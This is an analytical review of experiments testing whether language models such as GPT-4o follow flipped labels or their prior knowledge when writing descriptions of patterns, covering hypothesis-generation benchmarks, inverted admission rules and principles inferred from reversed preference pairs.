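Liu, Yu and He flipped the labels in two prompt formats. The first lists the demonstrations in two groups under headings, as in the template, and the second puts a label after each demonstration.

| Format | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Complete reversal | Following score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 62.72% | 59.96% | 37.28% | 0.11 |
| A label after each example | 62.78% | 61.90% | 37.22% | 0.03 |

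The last two columns are calculated from the others. If a description that is right 62.72 per cent of the time were reversed, it would be right 37.28 per cent of the time, a drop of 25.44 points. The actual drop was 2.76 points, or 0.11 of that. In the second format, the drop was 0.88 points, compared with 25.56 for a full reversal.

In the second format, descriptions written from flipped labels were also about as accurate as those written from no examples, at 61.90 and 62.12 per cent. Chance agreement between the data and the model's prior can't explain this match, because the data can't have agreed with the prior under both the original and the flipped labels.

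For the second format, Liu, Yu and He also report the average for each task, from which we can calculate separate following scores.

| Task | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Complete reversal | Following score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object hallucination | 57.0% | 57.8% | 43.0% | −0.06 |
| Unhealthy comments | 65.1% | 64.7% | 34.9% | 0.01 |
| Funny Reddit posts | 59.0% | 57.3% | 41.0% | 0.09 |
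| Truthful hotel reviews | 62.5% | 61.3% | 37.5% | 0.05 |
| Pneumonia | 70.3% | 68.5% | 29.7% | 0.04 |

The score for the hallucination task is the least reliable, because the descriptions for that task were only seven points better than guessing. An error of two points in the flipped accuracy would move that score by 0.14, compared with 0.05 for the X-rays. But no task came close to a complete reversal, and accuracy on the X-rays, which had the most room to fall, fell by less than two points.

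The paper also gives the accuracy of the best description in each set of five, which dropped from 68.56 to 65.15 per cent in the first format and from 67.88 to 67.49 per cent in the second. These figures measure a reversal less well, because the best description after a flip is the one that reversed least, so they would understate the reversal even if all five descriptions reversed completely.

Luck also inflates the highest of five accuracies. On 308 jokes, a worthless description typically scores within about three points of 50 per cent. If five worthless descriptions erred independently, the best would score 53 per cent on average.

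### The hotel reviews

In the grouped format with flipped labels, descriptions of truthful hotel reviews were about 4.5 points less accurate than those written without any demonstrations. Most of the other differences were below three points.

Liu, Yu and He don't specify whether the 4.5 points refer to the average description or the best one, and the label-following score depends a good deal on which they meant. If they meant the average, accuracy was about 52.5 per cent with flipped labels and 59.7 with correct ones, and the score is 0.37. If they meant the best description, accuracy was 64.6 per cent with flipped labels and 68.5 with correct ones, and the score is 0.11. On the first reading, this task accounts for about half of the total drop in the grouped format, and the other four tasks together score 0.06.

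To see which predictions had changed, they calculated the adverse correction rate (the share of right predictions that became wrong) and the beneficial correction rate (the share of wrong predictions that became right). For this test, the scorer received all five descriptions at once. Both rates were low in four of the tasks, but nearly half of the predictions changed for the hotel reviews.

The rates have a simple relation to the following score. Let *a* be the accuracy before the flip, and suppose both rates have the same value r. The items that are right afterwards are those that stayed right and those that became right, so the new accuracy is

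a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r = a − r(2a − 1)

Accuracy has dropped by r(2a − 1), so dividing the drop by 2a − 1 gives a following score of r. If both rates for the hotel reviews were close to one half, the descriptions taken together moved about halfway to a reversal.

We can't tell whether GPT-4o reversed some of the five and kept others, or switched to something irrelevant, because the paper prints no descriptions written from flipped labels for any of the five tasks.

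It is also unclear why the effect nearly disappeared in the second format, where the average for hotel reviews dropped by only 1.2 points, since a label right after each review would seem easier to use than a heading far above it. Perhaps the habits shared by the invented reviews are easier to notice when fifteen of them appear in a row. Or perhaps the order matters, if the flip put the invented reviews first. Liu, Yu and He did not report running both orders.

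### Random labels, missing classes and more examples

Three other versions of the grouped prompt used random labels, only the positive group, or only the negative group. Accuracy again stayed mostly within three points of its level with descriptions written without demonstrations. Positive examples alone gave slightly better descriptions in three tasks, but the differences could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.485, 0.460 and 0.899).

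The run with only negative examples is perhaps the most informative of these. A model that had seen only jokes marked unfunny described funny ones about as well as a model that had seen both kinds, which is easy to explain if neither learned much from the examples.

In the 2025 version, Liu, Yu and He added a test with 10 to 100 examples for jokes and X-rays. More examples did not help and sometimes seemed to hurt. Accuracy stayed between about 59 and 64 per cent for jokes and between about 70 and 75 per cent for X-rays, ranges that cover both the average description and the best. Liu, Yu and He suggest that models have trouble with long prompts, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve even if GPT-4o was using the examples.

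All of these demonstrations had correct labels. A hundred examples with flipped labels would have tested the prior better, since the evidence against it grows quickly with each example.

### What the raters preferred

In addition to the accuracy scores, a language model rated the descriptions from 1 to 5 for helpfulness (how well they capture the pattern and apply to new items) and for novelty. Descriptions written without demonstrations averaged 4.01 for helpfulness and 2.67 for novelty, compared with 3.95 and 2.45 for those written with demonstrations.

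The helpfulness scores can't show whether the demonstrations improved the descriptions, because nearly every description got the same score. With the one-prompt method, all twenty-five descriptions written without demonstrations got a 4.

The model also compared descriptions in pairs and had to choose the more helpful one. It favored those written without demonstrations for two of the three methods and those written with demonstrations for the third, HypoGeniC.

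Nine people made similar comparisons for the three tasks that don't require special expertise. They leaned towards the descriptions written without examples.

| Task | Preferred the one without demonstrations | Preferred the one with demonstrations | Hard to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful hotel reviews | 43.0% | 34.1% | 22.9% |
| Funny Reddit posts | 41.5% | 37.1% | 21.5% |
| Unhealthy comments | 37.8% | 34.8% | 27.4% |

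These preferences are slight, and they reflect how convincing the descriptions sound more than where they came from. In the questionnaire for unhealthy comments, raters saw two healthy comments and two unhealthy ones, then chose the better description. Four comments are too few to check a pattern against, so the raters had to use their own ideas of what makes a comment unhealthy. This favors a description that repeats common opinion, even if it misses something peculiar to the data. In any case, neither the people nor the model rated descriptions written from flipped labels.

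### Six texts called positive

In a smaller experiment, Liu, Yu and He examined which examples GPT-4o relied on. They gave it six texts presented as demonstrations of positive sentiment, zero to five of which were actually negative. They asked it to describe positive sentiment and list the demonstrations that supported its description, and repeated this with 50 random seeds.

GPT-4o consistently left out the negative texts. When they had replaced five of the six positive texts, it cited on average about one truly positive text, the only one left. The number of positive texts it cited began to change only when three had been replaced, presumably because until then enough remained for it to cite.

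This result shows that GPT-4o used the content of the demonstrations, because it distinguished the one positive text from the five negative ones. But it did not follow the labels, which marked all six as positive. In the main experiment, a model that ignored the examples could have produced an unchanged description. Here, GPT-4o seems to have sorted the texts using its prior knowledge and disregarded those that didn't fit the label.

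Most people would do the same. If they found five hostile remarks in a list labelled positive, they would assume that somebody had made a mistake, and six texts are unlikely to change what "positive sentiment" means. The experiment also never replaced all six texts, so GPT-4o always had at least one example that agreed with its prior. If all six had been replaced, it would have had to accept the labels, object to them or describe positive sentiment without a supporting example.

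### Other explanations for the small change

Liu, Yu and He conclude that the prior is "too strong to be overridden" by the demonstrations, even when all the labels are wrong. Their results fit this conclusion, but three features of the experiment could make the prior look stronger than it is.

#### The prompts named the task

Every prompt stated what the positive class was and asked only for a list of hypotheses, so GPT-4o had no good way to report a suspected labelling error.

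No condition used neutral labels, so we can't tell how far the descriptions would have reversed if the prompt had asked only how Group A differed from Group B. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) gives some idea of how much a name can matter when models predict numbers. When the variable names weren't meaningful, the models had no default preference and followed the examples. Meaningful names gave the models a starting expectation, and their predictions moved towards the examples as more examples contradicted it. With as many as twenty contradicting examples, the names' influence fell towards zero. Four of the five models behaved this way.

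Thirty contradictory demonstrations had no comparable effect on GPT-4o's descriptions. But the numerical task required one prediction from a short list of examples, and the relation between the numbers was presumably much easier to see than the difference between a good joke and a bad one.

#### Some of the patterns were weak

A description of funny posts was right only about 59 per cent of the time. If that reflects the real strength of the pattern, thirty flipped labels are weak evidence against a firm belief. For a pattern that holds for 60 per cent of items, they favour the reversed pattern by only about 11 to 1, so it would be quite reasonable for a model to keep the old description.

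The same defence is much less convincing for the X-rays. For a pattern that holds for 70 per cent of items, thirty labels favour the reversal by about 26,000 to 1, but the following score was 0.04. A radiologist might still have kept the old description and assumed the labels were mixed up, but the reported results don't show whether GPT-4o detected the conflict.

#### The scorer knew the task

The main tests again used GPT-4o as the scorer. Its prompt included the question of whether a post was funny or a review truthful, so it could have relied on its own judgement instead of the description.

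Liu, Yu and He had the scorer classify the test items without any description to see how well it could do alone. They compared the results with those from the best descriptions that iterative refinement produced without demonstrations, which did better in all five tasks. An average description compares less favorably with the scorer alone. The table uses the descriptions written from correct labels in the second format.

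| Task | Scorer without a description | Scorer with an average description |
|---|---|---|
| Object hallucination | 57.8% | 57.0% |
| Unhealthy comments | 67.5% | 65.1% |
| Funny Reddit posts | 58.8% | 59.0% |
| Truthful hotel reviews | 51.4% | 62.5% |
| Pneumonia | 56.0% | 70.3% |

In the first three tasks, the description added nothing to what the scorer could do by itself, so the low following scores could in principle come from the scorer. The description clearly mattered for the hotel reviews and the X-rays, which makes those two tasks better evidence about what GPT-4o wrote.

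Another test in the 2025 version makes the scorer a less likely explanation. Liu, Yu and He gave the scorer deliberately useless descriptions, for example that a comment is unhealthy if it contains numbers and food items. The scorer classified 49.5 per cent of the comments correctly with this description and 67.5 per cent with none, so it must have applied the irrelevant rule instead of classifying the comments as it would have without a description. In the other tasks, rules about trees, music or colours also brought accuracy to almost exactly 50 per cent.

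They also wrote one misleading description per task, meant to sound plausible. For hotel reviews, they wrote that a review containing only positive words is truthful, which is nearly the opposite of GPT-4o's usual claim that truthful reviews mention both good and bad points. Accuracy with this description dropped to 41.6 per cent. The average across the five misleading descriptions was 44.8 per cent, so the scorer could register a reversal, though perhaps only partly.

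If the lowest average this scorer would have produced after a complete reversal were 44.8 per cent instead of 37, the observed drops would still be only 0.15 of the possible drop in the first format and 0.05 in the second. A scorer that relied on its own judgement in some cases may have lowered the following scores somewhat, but it's hard to see how it could have hidden a general reversal. The 44.8 per cent figure is a rough guide because the misleading descriptions were not exact opposites of GPT-4o's own, and there was only one for each task.

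In the appendix check that left the task out of the scorer's prompt, descriptions averaged 59.1 per cent when written without demonstrations and 59.3 per cent when written with correctly labelled ones. Both averages are about three points lower than with the usual prompt, where they were also nearly equal. For jokes, the averages were only 54.1 and 54.8 per cent, so there was little for flipped labels to reverse.

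The check supports the finding that demonstrations added little on average. It did not cover flipped labels, so it provides no direct evidence about whether descriptions reversed. It also shows that results for single tasks are unstable. With the usual scorer, demonstrations made the X-ray descriptions 2.7 points worse, but in the check they made them 3.3 points better. For hotel reviews, an improvement of 2.7 points became a loss of 4.9.

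The X-rays are the best evidence that GPT-4o kept its old description, because the pattern was fairly strong and the scorer needed the description to find it. But they are also the task where an expert would have the most reason to distrust the labels. For the hotel reviews, the prior is less certain and the scorer also needed the description. There, the labels had a visible effect in one format and hardly any in the other. The prior clearly dominated in these prompts, but the experiment can't show that GPT-4o was unable to describe a reversed pattern when asked for one.

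### Since 2024

The published paper added the tests with useless descriptions and with more demonstrations, but still used models from 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated the flips on a model from 2025 or 2026. Newer models may be better at detecting what the labels have in common. But they may also have stronger priors or be more likely to detect that the labels were swapped, and either would keep their descriptions from changing much. Liu, Yu and He raise the possibility that smaller models would learn more from the examples because they have less prior knowledge.

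Later experiments with swapped labels have mostly asked models to classify single items, as *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* did with small open models. No later experiment seems to have tested how swapped labels affect class descriptions for humour or research ideas.

The nearest equivalent for writing is *The human-authorship halo* (2025), which swaps the labels on who wrote a text. Fourteen models compared pairs of texts in 30 literary styles, one by a human author and one by an AI, and explained which matched the style better. They made 17,640 judgements in total, with no authorship labels, with correct labels and with the two labels swapped. A model sometimes praised a feature of a text under one label and criticised it under the other.

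Changing the labels can thus reverse a model's written reasons, even when the text stays the same. But these labels activate a prior about how well people and machines write, and a model can follow both that prior and the label. With the flipped jokes and hotel reviews, GPT-4o had to choose between its prior and the label. The literary test also asked the models to judge two texts at a time, so they never had to work out from a set of examples what the texts under one label had in common.

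## Inverted admission rules: recovering a pattern that contradicts expectation

When Liu, Yu and He swapped the labels on jokes and hotel reviews, nobody could say exactly what GPT-4o should have written, because nobody knows the true rule for what makes a joke funny. *HypoBench*, published by Haokun Liu and colleagues in April 2025 and revised in February 2026, avoids this problem by using invented college applications. The researchers wrote the admission rules themselves, then inverted them so that students with an F in Math get in instead of students with an A. Three of the four models they tested recovered simple inverted rules, but average recovery fell below 15 per cent for complicated ones.

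### The applications and their rules

Each application lists facts about a student, such as grades in Math and English, number of publications, extracurricular activities and recommendation letters. A decision tree, which is a series of questions about these facts, determines who gets in. The shallowest tree has one question, such as whether the student has an A in Math. A deeper tree combines several questions, so an A in Math might count only for students with at least two publications.

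The easiest version has one feature, one question and no exceptions. Each of the others raises one of four things: the number of features (up to 15), the depth of the tree (up to four), the share of wrong outcomes (up to 30 per cent) or the number of irrelevant facts (up to ten). Each of these has three harder levels, which makes 13 versions including the easiest, and every version has an inverted counterpart. The HypoBench website lists 26 versions and 7,800 applications, an average of 300 per version.

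Because the experimenters know the rule, they can compare a description with it directly, without asking a scorer to classify new students. They can also be sure that the pattern is strong. In ten of the thirteen versions the rule has no exceptions, so a single rejection of a student with an A is enough to refute the familiar rule. Even if 30 per cent of the outcomes are wrong, 200 applications favour the true rule over its exact opposite by about 3 × 10^29 to 1. Weak evidence could explain why a model keeps its old description of funny jokes, but it can't explain why a model would keep the familiar admission rule.

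A model still has one possible reason not to follow the labels. No real college prefers an F, so the model could infer that somebody had mixed up the admitted and rejected students.

The inversion also differs slightly from a label flip. Swapping the labels under the rule "students with an A get in" would admit everyone without an A. The inverted rule admits students with an F, and a student with a C might not get in under either rule. A model that just negated its prior would therefore write a description that is only partly right.

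Haokun Liu and colleagues generated the descriptions for this test with HypoGeniC, which writes new descriptions from the errors of the old ones, using 200 examples and a bank of twenty descriptions. The description "students with an A in Math get in" would fail repeatedly on the inverted data, and HypoGeniC would drop it. The model still has to come up with the F rule, but it gets far more help than GPT-4o got from the single flipped prompt in the five-task study.

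### The hypothesis discovery rate

*HypoBench* measures success with the *hypothesis discovery rate*:

discovery rate = share of true features found × correctness of their stated relationship

GPT-4o rates both parts. For the first, it checks whether the model's descriptions mention any of the same features as each true rule, ignoring the direction. For the second, it scores the stated relationship on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. Its instructions include an example very close to the inverted rules. If the true rule admits students with an A in Math and the description says that students with an F get in, the relationship scores 0.

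Suppose there are two true rules, both inverted: students with an F in Math get in, and so do students with no publications.

| Description | Features found | Relationship | Discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with an F in Math get in, and so do students with no publications | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Students with an A in Math get in, and so do students with no publications | 2 of 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
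| Students with an F in Math get in | 1 of 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Students with an A in Math get in, and so do students with many publications | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Students with good recommendation letters get in | 0 of 2 | none to rate | 0 |

In the second row, the model has named Math but stated the wrong direction, so the relationship score is 0.5, the average of 0 and 1. The description in the fourth row, which a model would write from its prior alone, scores 0, and so does the last description, which is about something irrelevant. We therefore can't tell from a low discovery rate whether the model followed its prior or described something irrelevant. Scores for the two components would help to separate these cases, but Haokun Liu and colleagues report only the product of the two for the inverted rules.

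They do report the components averaged over all the synthetic tasks, which also include predicting votes, personal preferences and shoe purchases. With HypoGeniC, the four models found between 93 and 98 per cent of the true features, but the relationships they stated scored only 0.43 to 0.48. So most of the loss came from what the models wrote about the features. Finding the features is the easier part, since twenty descriptions have enough room to mention every fact in a short application. It would be harder in *Searching for What Matters* (2026), which plants 351 artificial mechanisms in datasets with realistic variable names, because its tasks have 53 to 65 visible features. That paper also distinguishes finding the right variables from getting their conditions, direction and magnitude right.

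Since GPT-4o does the rating, Haokun Liu and colleagues compared its ratings with those of human annotators. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.71 for whether the features matched. It was 0.64 for the relationship scores, using a weighted version that penalizes near misses less than large disagreements. This level of agreement is good enough for comparing averages, but less so for trusting any single rating. Ratings of simple inverted rules are probably among the more reliable ones because the instructions spell out that case, while a rule with four conditions leaves more room for disagreement about partial credit.

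### What the models recovered

Haokun Liu and colleagues tested three models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, and one from January 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

The models first had to guess the normal admission rules without seeing any applications. In the easiest version, every model's discovery rate was above 50 per cent. With HypoGeniC and the data, Llama and DeepSeek reached 100 per cent, but much of that success could have come from knowing that colleges favour good grades. Inverting the rule makes this knowledge useless, so a model has to use the outcomes to recover the rule.

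With one or five features, or with trees of depth one or two, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek still recovered the inverted rules, but GPT-4o-mini did not. As the rules became more complex, all four models did badly, with an average discovery rate below 15 per cent.

Complex rules are hard to recover even when they agree with expectation, so that collapse is not necessarily due to the prior. The table compares normal and inverted rules by depth. The results for normal rules at depths two to four come mainly from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. It received all the training data at once and wrote twenty descriptions.

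| Depth of the tree | Normal rule | Inverted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Llama and DeepSeek 100% | Every model except GPT-4o-mini recovered it |
| 2 | o3 100% | Every model except GPT-4o-mini recovered it |
| 3 | o3 45%, GPT-4o-mini 30% | Below 15% on average |
| 4 | o3 25% | Below 15% on average |

On the normal rules, o3's score fell from 100 per cent to 25 as the trees got deeper. One reason may be a shortage of data, since a tree of depth four can have sixteen leaves, with only about a dozen of the 200 training applications for each. At depth three, the average score on the inverted rules was less than half of GPT-4o-mini's score on the normal rule, which suggests that inversion had an effect beyond that of depth. At depth four, scores on the normal rules were already too low for inversion to reduce them much. These are rough comparisons, because o3 worked without HypoGeniC's feedback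 and the inverted results are averages over other models. *HypoBench* has no result for o3 on the inverted rules.

A gap between normal and inverted rules can also arise in two ways. The prior may keep the model from describing the inverted rule, or it may supply part of the normal one. In the voting and personality tasks, random numbers determine which features of a tweet go with which class, so these tasks give some idea of how models perform when the prior does neither. Without data, every model recovered less than 20 per cent of these rules. With HypoGeniC, the best results in the easiest versions were 66.7 per cent for voting and 48.3 per cent for personality, and every model stayed below 40 per cent in the hardest ones. Tweets are messier than lists of grades, so this is only a rough baseline, but models evidently have trouble recovering complicated patterns even when the prior doesn't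 contradict them.

The data can contain a rule that the model fails to extract. In *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, Yang, Wu and Yue (2026) compared models' own descriptions with the results of a program that searches systematically for logical rules. They planted two rules in each set of 100 short texts and flipped 10 per cent of the training labels at random. One task was about which shoes suit a business occasion and the other about arrangements of coloured pieces. Using HypoGeniC, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B reached between 52 and 83 per cent accuracy for the shoes and between 47 and 73 for the pieces. When the same models only translated the texts into logical facts and the program searched for the rules, accuracy rose to about 88 per cent for the shoes and 77 to 81 for the pieces. The results are averages over three test sets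 of only twenty items each, so small differences mean little, but GPT-4o's rise from 52 to 88 per cent on the shoes was large.

#### GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek

GPT-4o-mini's failure on the simple inverted rules is hard to explain as general weakness, because it had the highest average discovery rate of the four models across all the synthetic tasks, at 46 per cent. It seems to have had particular trouble with rules that contradicted expectation. This matters for the five-task study, which tested flipped labels only on GPT-4o, a model from the same family. Qwen or Llama might have reversed more of their descriptions there, though nobody has shown this.

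DeepSeek consistently did better than the other three models on the more complex inverted rules. It is a Llama model trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Haokun Liu and colleagues suggest that this "thinking-mode" helps when the prior offers little guidance. That is plausible, because a model that first writes out which students got in may pick up the Fs before it writes a description. The comparison with the ordinary Llama model also supports this explanation, but training on another model's text changes more than whether a model reasons before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

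Across the synthetic tasks, DeepSeek's discovery rate fell more steeply than the other models' rates, from 93.8 per cent at the easiest level to 40.0 per cent with noisy outcomes and 38.3 per cent with irrelevant features. On the inverted admission rules, however, noise and irrelevant facts hurt Qwen most, and with many irrelevant facts it recovered nothing. Perhaps the extra facts gave Qwen more plausible explanations to choose from, so it never had to choose one that sounded absurd.

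### Whether examples improve descriptions at all

Besides its synthetic tasks, *HypoBench* has seven based on real data, and its results on those conflict with the five-task study's. Liu, Yu and He found that GPT-4o's descriptions were about as accurate without demonstrations as with them. Haokun Liu and colleagues found that data helped every model they tested, at least with HypoGeniC. The table gives the average accuracy on new domains, such as hotel reviews from other cities and websites.

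| Model | Descriptions written without data | One prompt with examples | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.4% | 66.1% | 71.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 63.4% | 74.5% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.8% | 68.2% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 62.9% | 61.6% | 70.0% |

For Qwen, that is a gain of more than fourteen points.

The studies disagree partly because they define "without data" differently. In *HypoBench*, the model sees only a description of the task, whereas refinement and HypoGeniC in the five-task study still used rankings from labelled data. If we match the *HypoBench* comparison by comparing that study's refinement with demonstrations to a single prompt with no data of any kind, accuracy rises from 62.1 to 66.7 per cent. HypoGeniC gained only about one point over the same prompt, but it had fewer examples (50, compared with 200 in *HypoBench*) and a smaller bank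 of descriptions (five, compared with twenty).

Differences in method can't explain the results for a single prompt, because neither study gave the model any feedback and *HypoBench* used fewer examples, ten instead of thirty. The choice of model seems to matter a good deal here. When *HypoBench* tested descriptions on the same domains the examples came from, one prompt with examples raised Qwen's accuracy by almost eleven points and Llama's by almost five, but GPT-4o-mini's rose only from 61.4 to 62.4 per cent and DeepSeek's fell slightly. GPT-4o's gain in the five-task study was similarly small, at 0.6 points.

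A result from Liu, Yu and He complicates this explanation. They also tested a Qwen model of the same size, Qwen2-VL-72B, and demonstrations didn't help it. It was an earlier model that also handled images, so the two models may differ in how well they use examples. The tasks may also explain the different results.

#### Who applies the descriptions

In their main comparison, Haokun Liu and colleagues had each model apply its own descriptions. They also exchanged descriptions between models, using a method that combines data with findings from research papers. Qwen's descriptions gave the right answer 78.0 per cent of the time when Qwen applied them and 64.7 per cent when GPT-4o-mini did. This thirteen-point drop is nearly as large as Qwen's whole gain from the data. A description can thus contain useful information that one scorer fails to use. Liu, Yu and He relied on GPT-4o as their main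 scorer and might have missed some improvements for this reason.

Scoring one description at a time is a less likely cause. Liu, Yu and He repeated their comparison with all five descriptions in the scorer's prompt, and demonstrations still made little difference on average. The one-prompt method averaged 66.3 per cent without them and 65.7 per cent with them.

The synthetic tasks avoid this difficulty because the discovery rate compares a description directly with the true rule, without requiring any classification. Without data, the four models recovered between 14 and 24 per cent of the rules. A single prompt with examples raised this to between 29 and 31 per cent, and HypoGeniC raised it to between 41 and 46 per cent. This is the best evidence that examples can improve the descriptions. However, random numbers set many of the rules in these tasks, so the models' prior had little to contribute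 and was easy to improve on.

#### Different tasks, and one in common

Data may also add more to what a model already knows on the real tasks in *HypoBench*. Besides tweets and citations, these include predicting which headline gets more clicks and whether a person or an AI wrote a story. A model may have only weak expectations about these tasks, whereas its training text covers the signs of pneumonia extensively. We can't tell from the averages whether the gains came from such tasks.

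The two studies share only one task, the hotel reviews. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) later used the same 1,600 Chicago reviews with a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers asked the model for patterns in truthful and deceptive reviews under three conditions, then had it classify the reviews with those patterns in the prompt.

| Source of the patterns | Accuracy |
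|---|---|
| Prior knowledge alone | 59.9% |
| Thirty truthful and thirty deceptive reviews | 62.7% |
| Thirty words that a simple classifier found predictive | 69.6% |
| No patterns at all | 66.9% |

Sixty labelled reviews improved on the prior by about three points, but Haiku did worse with either set of patterns than with none. The list of words was the only source that helped. Qu and colleagues made the list by training a standard statistical classifier on the reviews and keeping the words that were predictive in all ten training runs. One of the words for deceptive reviews was "Chicago". They then asked Haiku and three other models what patterns might explain the words, and pooled the answers. One answer was that people who invent a stay tend to repeat the names of prominent places and brands.

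The comparison somewhat favours the word list, because Qu and colleagues drew the words from the same reviews they used for testing. When they trained a classifier on the Chicago reviews and tested it on reviews from Houston, New York and Los Angeles, adding the patterns to the words still raised accuracy from 74.0 to 77.9 per cent.

So the hotel reviews did contain the information, and Haiku could describe it once something else had identified it. Haiku got much less from reading sixty reviews in a prompt. Thirty demonstrations may similarly have been too few for GPT-4o to detect the pattern. If so, its unchanged descriptions after a flip would be weaker evidence about the strength of its prior.

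*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) introduces ExperiGen, a system for generating hypotheses. It requires each new hypothesis to be novel so that the model doesn't keep rediscovering common explanations. In the paper's tests, ExperiGen found more valid hypotheses than earlier methods at every dataset size, and needed much less computation than HypoGeniC as the datasets grew.

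## Reversed preferences: inferring principles from flipped comparisons

Flipping a set of preferences most directly challenges a model's prior notion of quality, because it makes the worse answer in each pair the preferred one. Findeis and colleagues ran this test in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024, revised 2025). GPT-4o wrote principles from flipped preferences, then used them to choose between the answers in new pairs. Its choices matched 66 per cent of the flipped preferences, compared with 27 per cent when it chose by its own standards. The principles had almost completely reversed, but much of the reversal came from a step that discards principles if they fail to predict the labels.

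### From pairs of answers to a list of principles

In constitutional AI, a written list of principles (a "constitution") guides a model's feedback on answers. Findeis and colleagues work backwards from the preferences to the principles, in five steps:

1. **Generate.** A model sees one pair of answers at a time, headed "selected sample" and "other sample". It proposes several principles that might explain the choice, each starting with "Select the response that" and at most ten words long.
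2. **Cluster.** A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. **Sample.** The program keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. **Test.** A model applies every remaining principle to the training pairs. For each pair, it votes for one of the answers or marks the principle as irrelevant. The program compares the votes with the labels.
5. **Filter.** The program drops principles that don't help to predict the labels, along with those that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of pairs. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top five.

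Findeis and colleagues use two prompts for each pair in the generation step. The first is neutral. In the second, they tell the model that the annotator was looking for bad answers, so that users wouldn't see them, and ask for principles that pick out a bad trait. They added the second prompt because they had trouble getting a diverse enough set of principles from one. They use the same two prompts for original and flipped labels, so neither prompt indicates whether the labels were flipped.

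These prompts avoid two problems with the prompts in the five-task study. They never describe the selected answer as better, so "selected" works much like a neutral label. The model also has little reason to suspect a labelling mistake, because the labels only record a choice. The second prompt also gives a motive for choosing badly.

Findeis and colleagues evaluate a finished list of principles by giving it to a scorer together with a new pair of answers. The scorer has to choose between the answers by following the principles where they apply, and choose at random where they don't. For comparison, a *default judge* chooses the better answer without a list.

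### Thirty made-up pairs

The first test used the three artificial datasets that Findeis and colleagues built around a model's likely preferences. Each has thirty pairs, ten for each of three principles. Every pair about truth, helpfulness or politeness answers one of three questions: what the capital of the US is, where to travel in the UK, and "Can you help me?" A January 2024 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the principles and applied them to the same thirty pairs. The table shows how often its choices matched the labels, averaged over six runs.

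| Preferred answers | Default judge | With inferred principles |
|---|---|---|
| Cats, green and lemon ice cream | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite | 100% | 92.2% |
| False, useless and impolite (the same pairs, flipped) | 0% | 84.4% |

With principles inferred from the flipped pairs, the scorer agreed with the original labels 15.6 per cent of the time. The label-following score, which is 0 for no reversal and 1 for complete reversal, is (92.2 − 15.6) / (2 × 92.2 − 100), or 0.91.

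The most accurate list from the flipped pairs favoured answers that lacked enthusiasm, had a dismissive tone or gave "incorrect details about the US capital". GPT-3.5-Turbo could evidently describe preferences that differed from its own. But the contrast was hard to miss, because in ten pairs one answer named Washington and the other gave a reason why the capital was Paris. The test also didn't include other questions, where a principle about the US capital wouldn't help.

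### Real preferences from AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a set of 648 pairs of answers, each rated by four people. Findeis and colleagues used the majority choice as the original label. In each of six runs, they drew 65 pairs for writing the principles and 65 others for testing them. A May 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote the principles and applied them.

| Method | Agreement with original labels | Agreement with flipped labels |
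|---|---|---|
| Default judge | 72.6% | 26.9% |
| Default judge with every choice inverted | 27.9% | 72.3% |
| Principles written without seeing any labels | 69.0% | 30.2% |
| Small reward model trained on the same pairs | 69.2% | 38.5% |
| Principles inferred from the labels | 68.5% | 66.4% |

The third row is a baseline for the prior, because GPT-4o had no labels to learn from. For each pair, it wrote down what makes an answer good or bad, then chose the good one. It did about as badly on the flipped preferences as the default judge. The fourth row is a model with 400 million parameters that scores answers directly. Its developers had already trained it on ordinary preferences, and a few dozen flipped pairs were not enough to reverse those preferences.

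Principles inferred from the original labels were right 68.5 per cent of the time. Those inferred from the flipped labels agreed with the original labels 33.6 per cent of the time, so the label-following score is 34.9/36.9, or about 0.94. In the five-task study, which also used GPT-4o, the scores were 0.11 and 0.03.

The six runs differed a good deal. Agreement with the flipped labels ranged from 53.8 to 72.3 per cent, which corresponds to following scores from 0.60 to 1.10 if we compare each run with the average for the original labels. (A score can exceed 1 when the flipped principles happen to work better than the original ones.)

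The content of the printed lists may explain the range in accuracy. The most accurate list favoured simple, unengaging language, "incorrect or nonsensical logic" and missing detail. The least accurate list included principles favouring technical language and keeping the original order of entities, which are hardly faults. Even the most accurate list had a principle favouring clear and concise takeaways, which fits the usual idea of quality.

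Findeis and colleagues repeated the flipped test with 324 training pairs and 324 test pairs. Agreement with the flipped labels was 61.5 per cent with the principles and 33.8 per cent for the default judge. The default judge's choices were closer to chance than in the smaller test, so these preferences were probably harder to predict, which would make the result look weaker. They didn't report results on the larger set for principles from the original labels. If we use the default judge's agreement with the original labels instead, the following score is 0.85 for the larger test and 0.86 for the smaller one.

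### Learning that the preferences are reversed

Inverting every choice of the default judge, GPT-4o, produced 72.3 per cent agreement with the flipped labels, about six points more than the inferred principles did. A method could therefore get a high following score on AlpacaEval without a close reading of the pairs, by assuming only that these raters prefer what GPT-4o rejects.

Similarly, Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles that contradict the scorer's usual preferences may elicit an "opposite persona" when it applies them, so that it also picks worse answers for pairs the principles don't cover. They propose this to explain why agreement rose to 70.0 per cent when they left near-duplicate principles in the list. If they are right, a list of five general faults could score well even if it describes the raters' choices poorly.

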